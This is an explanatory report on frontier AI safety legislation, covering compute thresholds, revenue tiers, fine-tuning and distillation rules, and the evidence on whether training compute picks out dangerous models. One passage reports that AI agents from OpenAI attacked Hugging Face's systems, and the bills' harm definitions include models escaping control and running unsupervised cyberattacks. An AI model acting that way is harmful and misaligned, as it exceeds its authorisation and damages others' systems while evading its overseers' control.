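# Frontier AI safety bills: training thresholds, certification duties and hazardous-capability exemptions

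## What is a frontier AI safety bill?

A frontier AI safety bill is proposed legislation that aims to prevent rare but very large harms by placing legal duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or carry out a cyberattack on its own that does a billion dollars of damage. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws of this kind, and the European Union has comparable rules in its much broader AI Act. Members of the US Congress have proposed several federal versions.

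Most other AI laws regulate a particular use, such as chatbots for children or software that screens job applicants. A frontier bill regulates the model itself and the company that made it, often before anyone outside the company has used the model. The two can overlap. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that a law about how companies offer a product to the public can end up requiring them to change how they train or test the underlying model.

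### How developers build the models

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A program that only plays chess does not meet this definition, however large it is.

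Such a model contains a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The weights start out more or less random, so the network's output is gibberish at first. During training, software feeds the network text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then calculates how a small change to each weight would have improved the prediction and adjusts the weights accordingly. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a network that can write code, translate, or answer questions about chemistry. Because developers don't program these abilities individually, they learn much of what a new model can do by testing it after training, which is why testing is so prominent in these bills.

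All of this is arithmetic, and one can count it. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of such operations that go into a model. For the usual kind of language model a simple approximation works well:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

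Of the six operations, about two make the prediction and about four compute the corrections. If a design switches on only part of the network for each token, only that part counts. A model with one trillion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 operations, which is the threshold in several American laws. A developer with 25,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would need ten million seconds, or nearly four months, to perform that many. FLOP here means the total number of operations, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. News reports often confuse the two. The total appeals to legislators in good part because developers can estimate it from their plans before training starts.

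The long first run is called pre-training. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new and usually much smaller sets of data, such as examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. These steps turn a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Other people with access to the model can fine-tune it too, and can remove the refusals that way. Drafters therefore have to decide whose model it is when one company alters another's, and whether the extra computing counts towards the threshold. The FRONTIER Act as introduced adds the computing from the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run. It also counts integer operations alongside floating-point ones, so that a developer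 cannot stay below the threshold by changing the number format.

Once training ends, the weights are a large file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Many leading companies keep the file on their own servers and sell access, so they can watch for misuse or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. An open-weight release means publishing the file. Researchers can then study the model's internals, and businesses can run it privately without asking permission, but the developer cannot recall it or stop others from removing its safeguards by fine-tuning. Theft of the weights has much the same result. The FRONTIER Act therefore lists unauthorised access to weights as a "critical safety incident", and it gives the release of weights as an example of a change that can call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

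### What the drafters have to decide

Anyone drafting a frontier AI safety bill must decide who is covered, which harms matter, what developers must do, how they demonstrate compliance, and what the penalties are for violations. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is a useful example because it addresses each question fairly completely. Trahan's office sets out the bill's answers in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

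Frontier AI safety bills normally use training compute as the first test of which models they cover. Many drafters then add a financial test, so that the heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford them. The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending, and each higher tier carries all the duties of the tiers below. A drafter may also want to exempt a model that crosses the compute threshold but turns out not to be dangerous. Early versions of California's SB 1047 did this through a "limited duty exemption" for developers who could show that their model had no hazardous capability. The idea is attractive, but whether it works depends on what evidence is accepted.

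The definition of harm keeps the bill from covering every kind of harm AI can cause. Statutes use the term "critical harm" or "catastrophic risk" and define it by a threshold of deaths, injuries or monetary damage, usually with a list of ways the model might cause it. In the FRONTIER Act, those ways are helping with weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and escaping the control of the model's developer or user. The definition doesn't cover a hiring tool that discriminates or a chatbot that gives one person ruinous medical advice, which are left to other laws.

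The central duty in most of these measures is to have a safety framework, meaning the developer's own written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. Companies had published such documents voluntarily for years but could rewrite or ignore them. A legal duty to comply lets an attorney general enforce them. Because a developer could still write weak rules, the bill has a new Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for what a framework contains.

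Developers also have to publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the authorities of serious safety incidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

The government can check that developers have met these duties by taking their word, perhaps through a certification (a signed statement with penalties for lying), by requiring an outside audit, or by testing the models itself. The FRONTIER Act relies on two kinds of outsiders. A compliance auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, while an independent verification organisation, a private body with a federal licence, judges whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. For example, a company that promised one week of testing for help with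 bioweapons, and did it, would pass the audit, but the verification organisation could still conclude that a week was far too short. Large developers would need the audit every year, and only the very largest would also need the verification organisation.

Under nearly all these measures, an attorney general or a regulator can seek financial penalties for violations. Some federal proposals go further. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. SB 53 and similar measures in New York and Illinois concentrate on disclosure and reporting, and this difference in ambition has recurred since 2023.

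### The measures and where they stand

| Measure | What happened | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | President Biden issued it in October 2023; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | No longer in effect |
| SB 1047 (California) | Introduction in February 2024; the governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Never became law |
| AI Act (European Union) | Entered into force in August 2024 | In force; duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 |
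| SB 53 (California) | The governor signed it in September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The governor signed it in December 2025; amendments followed in 2026 | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act (US Congress) | Sponsors released it on 4 June 2026 | Discussion draft |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 | Enacted |
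| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (US Congress) | Introduction on 23 July 2026 | Not passed; a revised version is in circulation |

Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the federal government. Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, as Axios recalled in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, and state legislators were already trying to write one by then. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, objecting among other things that it singled out models by size and cost without regard to how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law focused on publication and incident reports. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws, and Illinois also required outside audits.

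Congress took up frontier AI safety after the states did. Its first serious attempt, Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act, covered subjects from workforce training to model testing, and its frontier provisions closely followed the three state laws. In return for federal rules, the draft would have barred states from regulating AI model development for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill. LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and a referral to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology.

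Pressure then grew after AI agents from OpenAI attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted to add language on keeping models contained and pushed for a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. On 16 September ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to act on what they called "warning shots", in a letter that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan published with *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The next day Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

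The newest texts are stronger. By 4 December, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, three serious frontier bills were on the table, all with a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a government power to block dangerous models:

- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally joined the new version.
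- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and the only one of the three with formal support from both parties.

Unlike the June draft, none of the bills would override stronger state laws. Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

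Meanwhile, the White House has relied on voluntary measures. Trump's June 2026 executive order invites developers to give government evaluators early access to their models for up to 30 days and expressly creates no mandatory licence, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since signed an accord with the administration. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. The bills would require some of the same things, but these pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

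At the start of December 2026, the United States has state frontier AI laws but no federal one. Any bill the current Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of the federal bills will very probably have to reintroduce them.

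## Which models and developers does a bill cover?

Most frontier AI safety bills apply a compute threshold to the model and a financial test to the company. A few include a financial test in the definition of the model itself, which has large effects.

Developers can estimate compute before training, though it may not identify the dangerous models. Training cost is compute multiplied by its price, so it changes with chip rental prices. Revenue is not a measure of the model itself, but accountants already record it, and it is a fair guide to whether a company can afford lawyers and a testing team. A revenue threshold misses a company that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing. Development spending, the newest measure, could cover that company, although the FRONTIER Act combines it with revenue in a way that partly defeats this purpose.

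### SB 1047 and the price of computing

SB 1047's drafters changed the bill's definition of a covered model several times in 2024. The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows the deleted wording beside the new. The old wording covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if its developer used enough compute that one could reasonably expect the model to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, judged by commonly used benchmarks.

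The performance test was meant to account for progress in algorithms, which lets developers get the same results with less compute. Suppose that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every year. By 2026 a developer could match the 2024 standard with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and the bill would still have covered the model. In effect, the compute threshold would have fallen automatically. But nobody could point to the model that set the standard, so a developer would have had to compare its unfinished model with a hypothetical one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, described the bill's targets as "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

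The June amendment replaced the performance test with a cost test. To be covered, a model now had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that computing had to cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. Even a company that owned its data centres would have used cloud prices to calculate the cost.

The effect of the cost test is easiest to see with numbers. Take a model with 10^12 active parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens. By the approximation introduced earlier, its training compute is 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so it is over the compute threshold. To get the cost, one divides by the work a chip does in an hour and multiplies by the hourly price:

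cost = operations ÷ (useful operations per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second does 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 69 million chip-hours, which costs $139 million at $2 per chip-hour and $97 million at $1.40.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
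|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| $1.40 | $97 million | 1.03 × 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88 × 10^26 |

The model in the example uses a fifth more computing than the threshold and needs about 83 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour it costs $167 million and falls under the bill. Below $1.20 an hour it costs less than $100 million and is no longer covered, though it has the same parameters, the same data and presumably the same abilities. A chip that does twice the useful work for the same rent also halves the cost. Once the price falls below about $1.44 an hour, the $100 million figure becomes the real threshold, and the amount of computing it buys keeps rising as prices fall. The amendment had therefore replaced a threshold that would fall over time with one that would rise. The $100 million was also to increase each year from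 2026 with California's consumer prices, which would raise the threshold further.

This was at least partly deliberate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered critics by stressing that the $100 million was "baked into the definition" and that only the legislature could change it. If 10^26 operations one day cost $5 million, a threshold based only on compute will cover university groups and small start-ups that the cost test would have exempted. Whether exempting them is wise depends on whether a once-frontier model stops being dangerous when it becomes cheap to train. I wouldn't expect it to in general, because a fall in chip prices makes a given model available to more people without changing its abilities.

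A cost test also leaves the developer some discretion. The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) required the developer to "reasonably" assess the average market price at the start of training. It didn't specify whether that meant the on-demand price or the lower rate that large customers get by committing for years. For a run near the threshold, using $2 instead of $1.40 could determine whether the law applied.

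### From training cost to revenue

New York's legislators at first kept California's combination of compute and cost thresholds. The version of the RAISE Act they passed (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. It defined that cost more tightly than SB 1047 did, as the cost of the final training run at average published cloud prices in the United States, so failed runs, smaller experiments and salaries didn't count. The duties fell on a "large developer", one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models. The act excluded accredited universities to the extent that they were doing academic research.

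The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) drops training cost as a criterion and defines a frontier model as any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer becomes a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier draft set this threshold at $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the amended bill, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists the increase among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

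A fall in chip prices no longer takes a model out of California's law. The law also covers smaller companies that cross the compute threshold, but gives them lighter duties. The drawback is that a rich company with little revenue also gets the lighter duties.

New York followed California when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes it as a substantial overhaul of the version she had signed in December. The new definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's almost word for word, including the $500 million threshold. The change reduces the obligations of a start-up that has spent $200 million training one model and earned nothing. It would have been a large developer under the first version and is an ordinary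 frontier developer under the second. The amended act also exempts Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium, and academic research at New York's accredited colleges and universities.

The Illinois General Assembly adopted the same figures in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and many of its main obligations begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

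| Measure | Training compute | Money test | What the money test decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Over 10^26 | Over $100 million of compute | Whether the model is covered |
| RAISE Act as passed | Over 10^26, or distilled from such a model | Over $100 million of compute for the model, or $5 million if distilled; over $100 million in total for the developer | Whether the developer has any duties |
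| SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year, with affiliates | Heavier duties |
| RAISE Act as amended | Over 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Heavier duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Heavier duties |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25, as a presumption | None | Not applicable |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26, with further conditions | None | Not applicable |
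| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI development spending, over 36 months, with affiliates | Heavier duties |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI development spending, over 36 months, with affiliates | Heaviest duties |

The European threshold is ten times lower than the American ones, and it works differently. The AI Act's stricter rules apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this class covers models with high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes a model has once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A provider may contest that presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission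 publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. California, New York and Illinois give their officials no equivalent way to cover a capable model trained with less compute.

At $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million by the calculation above. The European Commission's question-and-answer page *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated the cost at tens of millions of euros, citing the research group Epoch AI. The two figures assume different chips and prices, so they aren't strictly comparable, but by either one, far more companies can afford to reach the European threshold than the American one.

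South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on the largest AI systems. The Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations and adds conditions about the technology and its risks.

### How the FRONTIER Act's tiers work

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, treats anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model as a frontier developer. It sets no minimum revenue for this category. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the earlier Great American AI Act draft limited the term to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, so it would not have covered a lab with a huge model and no sales.

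The two upper tiers add revenue and spending together over the preceding 36 months, recalculated on the first day of every month. A fast-growing company can therefore move up within weeks of crossing a threshold, whereas under SB 53 it waits until the next calendar year. Because the sums cover three years, the $50 million revenue figure averages less than $17 million a year, compared with California's $500 million.

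The spending figure counts money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI of any kind, so it is much broader than the compute cost of one training run. A car manufacturer's work on self-driving would count if the manufacturer had also trained a frontier model. The listed activities don't include running finished models for customers, so if a data centre is used for both, someone will have to divide its costs between them.

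The federal bill's tiers single out different companies than SB 53 does. A lab that has earned $60 million and spent $1.2 billion over three years is a large developer under the federal bill but an ordinary frontier developer in California. An established software firm with $600 million in yearly revenue and $700 million in AI spending over three years is a large developer in California but not under the federal bill. A lab that has raised $5 billion, spent $3 billion of it and sold nothing avoids the heavier duties under both, because the federal tiers require revenue as well as spending. Such a lab can plainly afford to comply, and a drafter who wanted to cover it could base the test on spending alone.

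Counting affiliates is supposed to stop a rich group from avoiding coverage by keeping its AI lab in a small subsidiary. SB 53 counts entities under common control "directly or indirectly", as do the New York and Illinois laws. The FRONTIER Act's definition refers only to control through an intermediary. Read literally, it leaves out a parent that owns its lab directly, which would be the most common arrangement. This is probably a drafting error that would be easy to correct.

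### What counts towards the total

Like the FRONTIER Act, the three state laws add the compute from a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run, so the total accumulates from one version to the next. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model counts as a frontier model, even though neither stage reaches the threshold alone. California and New York also cover a person who has started training and "intends to use" enough compute, so a company can't delay coverage by leaving a run unfinished.

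The American definitions don't mention the computing used to make training data. Developers now use existing models to write much of that data, which can take a lot of computing. A recital to the EU's AI Act (part of the explanatory preamble) expressly counts generating synthetic data towards the training total, along with pre-training and fine-tuning. Under the American wording, a developer could argue that such work isn't part of the training run. None of the definitions counts the computing used to answer users' questions after release, although that can also affect how well a model performs.

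Things get harder when the second company in the chain isn't the first. SB 1047's drafters tried three rules for this in one summer.

Under the 5 June version, a fine-tuned model counted as a derivative of the original unless the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original. That threshold was 2.5 × 10^25 operations for a model trained with 10^26, and 2.5 × 10^26 for one trained with 10^27, so a company could do a lot of further training on a very large model and still have produced only a derivative. The company also had to know how much compute was used to train the original, which many developers don't publish.

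Two weeks later the committee's version replaced the proportion with a fixed number. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model, and whoever did the fine-tuning became the new model's developer. The rule was simpler to apply, but it had no dollar minimum, and a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have been able to change the number from 2027. This was hard to reconcile with the committee's assurance that the bill affected only models costing over $100 million to train. At $2 per chip-hour, fine-tuning at that level costs about $42 million, and in principle the agency could have set the threshold far lower.

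The final text added a minimum of $10 million. By the same arithmetic, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost less than that only if chips rented for under 48 cents an hour, so the minimum would rarely have mattered at the original compute threshold. But it limited the agency, because a hobbyist or small firm adapting an open-weight model would stay outside the bill however low the agency set that threshold. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says that someone who fine-tunes with less than $10 million of compute "is not a developer and has no obligations under the bill".

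The amendment seems to have created a new gap. The final text defines a "covered model derivative" to include a copy whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations *and* cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for $50,000, perhaps to remove its refusals, meets neither that definition nor the definition of a new covered model. The summary describes a derivative as any copy or modified version, which is very likely what the drafters intended. The original developer had to take reasonable care over derivatives, so the difference could have mattered in court.

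SB 53 has no separate rule for fine-tuned models and relies on its definition of a developer, as does New York's amended law. A frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. This protects a small firm that lightly adapts a very large open-weight model, since the firm's own compute is nowhere near 10^26 operations. But suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The finished model arguably exceeds the threshold, but neither company used that much compute, so on the most natural reading the model has no frontier developer. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act omit the words about how much compute the person has used, which gives a regulator more room to argue that the second company is responsible. The Commission's guidelines for the EU take a proportional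 approach like California's first one, under which a company that modifies a model usually takes on a provider's duties when it uses one third of the original compute.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, raises a different difficulty because the smaller model can come close to the larger one's performance with a small fraction of the computing. The original RAISE Act covered the smaller model if the larger one was a frontier model and the smaller one's compute cost exceeded $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys 3.6 × 10^24 operations, under 4 percent of the main threshold. But a company whose only frontier model was a distilled one costing $6 million would have had no duties, because it hadn't spent $100 million in total. In practice, the rule covered the big laboratories' own smaller models. The 2026 amendments removed it,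 and none of SB 53, SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act has a similar rule. The European guidelines come closer, since according to Technology's Legal Edge they still count a smaller, more efficient variant as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from was one.

### Who may change the thresholds

Chips and algorithms improve faster than legislatures usually act, so most drafters provide some way to revise the thresholds. Under SB 1047's final text, California's Government Operations Agency was to set new compute thresholds, higher or lower, by regulation from 2027. According to a bill digest from the California Legislature, a new board had to approve the regulations. The agency couldn't change the dollar amounts, which limited its power to cover more models because a model had to meet both the compute and dollar thresholds. With chips at $2 an hour, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations,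 so lowering the compute threshold below that would not have covered any additional models.

SB 53 gives nobody such a power. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, but legislators removed this provision, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour simple numbers like compute and revenue over tests of what a model can do. In the bill's findings, legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant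 catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services has a general power to make rules implementing the RAISE Act. That power probably doesn't extend to changing the thresholds, because they are set in the statute and the act has no provision for changing them. The office can recommend amendments in its annual reports from 2028, and Illinois's emergency management agency can do so from 2029. The Great American AI Act draft would also have produced only annual recommendations.

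The European Commission has the most discretion to change its threshold. It can amend the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and supplement it with benchmarks and other indicators. South Korea's government can change its figure by amending the decree.

The FRONTIER Act lets the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security increase, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years, and any change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the power as "calibrated to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk". The bill directs the Under Secretary to set each threshold where it best separates those developers from all others, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware.

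It is hard to see how an official could follow that instruction with a power only to raise thresholds. Rising revenues and inflation are reasons to raise a threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower one, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less computing. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to give serious help with a biological weapon, the Under Secretary could publish a finding that the threshold was too high, but lowering it would take another act of Congress. The restriction does give companies below the threshold some certainty, since no regulator can lower it to cover them.

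## Does training compute identify the dangerous models?

Defenders of compute thresholds see them as a first filter that picks out a few models from among thousands for closer inspection, not as a measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) made the best-known early case for this use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) called compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and advised against basing high-stakes decisions on it directly. A crude filter can be acceptable if it is easy to apply and lets few dangerous models through.

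The fullest recent defence is a study for the European Commission's research service, also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim (2025). They point out that a developer can estimate compute confidently before there is a model to test, in the last days before pre-training, once it has committed the chips and settled the design.

Compute is also fairly hard to hide. A regulator can estimate it from the model's size and training data, using the formula given earlier. It can also multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed achieved, usually 20 to 60 percent. The two estimates normally agree to within a factor of two, so a developer that understated its compute would have to falsify both sets of records consistently. Cloud companies' billing data could be another check. But most of the records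 come from the developer, and a factor of two matters near a threshold. A run declared at 8 × 10^25 operations might have used 1.6 × 10^26.

Training compute predicts some abilities better than others. According to Erben and colleagues, pre-training compute correlates strongly with how well a model predicts the next token, and more weakly with its average score across many tasks. It doesn't reliably predict performance on any single task. This is a problem for a safety law that uses compute to identify dangerous models, because helping someone grow a pathogen is much closer to a single task than to an average of many.

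Sara Hooker made the early case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In a passage quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted". She also argued that small models often outperform larger ones, and that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific justification. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) likewise found nothing in the research literature to suggest that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are particularly likely to be catastrophic. They say most supporters of SB 1047 chose the figure to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

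Erben and colleagues accept much of Hooker's criticism. They mainly reply that regulating a dangerous small model doesn't require a lower threshold, because the European Commission can designate it individually. That is a good answer in Europe, but the American state laws give officials no such power.

### How many models are above the thresholds?

Epoch AI has made the most careful public count. Its researchers reviewed releases from the large laboratories, benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads. They calculated a model's compute where the developer had published its size and data, or its hardware and training time. Otherwise they often inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Their list, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 operations and another 22 that might be above it. Of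 the 33, 25 have a numerical estimate, and only two of those estimates exceed 10^26.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | At the threshold | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably not |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Yes | Perhaps |
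| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The European threshold covers models from 2023 that are now far behind the frontier. In mid-2025, the American threshold of 10^26 operations covered hardly any known models. GPT-4.5 was probably below it, though compute estimates are usually uncertain enough that it could have been above.

Both groups will grow if computing keeps getting cheaper and investment keeps rising. Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Epoch extended past trends in investment, chip prices, the length of training runs and the number of models released, then simulated how developers would divide the computing among models. Depending on how optimistic the assumptions were, the projections ranged from 10 to 80 models for 2027 and from 61 to 528 for 2030. Epoch counted only notable,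 publicly known models and didn't count later fine-tuned versions separately, so a regulator could face more.

Erben and colleagues made a similar projection for the European threshold. Their confidence intervals for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ran from 25 models to about 2,000, which is too wide a range for planning a regulator's staffing. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and aiming to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with a review twice a year.

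The study also considers setting the threshold automatically, at a tenth of the largest known training run. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, so that rule would give a threshold of 5 × 10^25, half the figure the study recommends. Leading companies could also influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose.

Grok 4's training compute is barely above the estimate for Grok 3, released in February 2025, although Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the long-run growth of frontier training compute at five times a year. Secrecy may explain part of the difference, since outsiders can't estimate a run when the developer withholds its details. Developers also use their chips for other work, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes heavy spending on experiments to find better training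 methods. It adds that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, both smaller, although xAI had pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model. So even among the leading models, ranking by size doesn't give the same order as ranking by ability.

### Reaching the same ability with less training

Researchers disagree about how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's estimate that it falls by a factor of roughly two to six each year. The table shows what such rates would mean for training a model that performs as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, if computing costs $2 per chip-hour, as in the earlier examples.

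| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed in 2026 | Cost in 2026 | Years until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | $35 million | 3.3 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | $15 million | 2.1 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | $4 million | 1.3 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could match the 2024 standard with a quarter of the compute set by the American threshold. At the fastest rate, the model would also fall below the European threshold.

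*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives newer estimates. The researchers estimated how much ability rises with compute within one family of models, and attributed the remaining improvement over time to better methods. Using Meta's first Llama family, they found that the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of five a year, with a 95 percent interval from two to ten. Using Llama 2, they found a factor of four, with an interval from one to ten, where one would mean no progress. Including distilled models, which they left out, might well have made the decline look faster.

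Efficiency gains may also come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares its own measurements with an earlier estimate that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold in a decade, or about 2.7 times a year. It finds that the size of the improvement depended on the size of the model. For tiny training runs of 10^16 operations, the decade's progress might amount to only 20-fold. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for 2023, switching from the older LSTM networks to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improved efficiency 352-fold. That switch accounted for 72 percent of the measured progress on a logarithmic scale.

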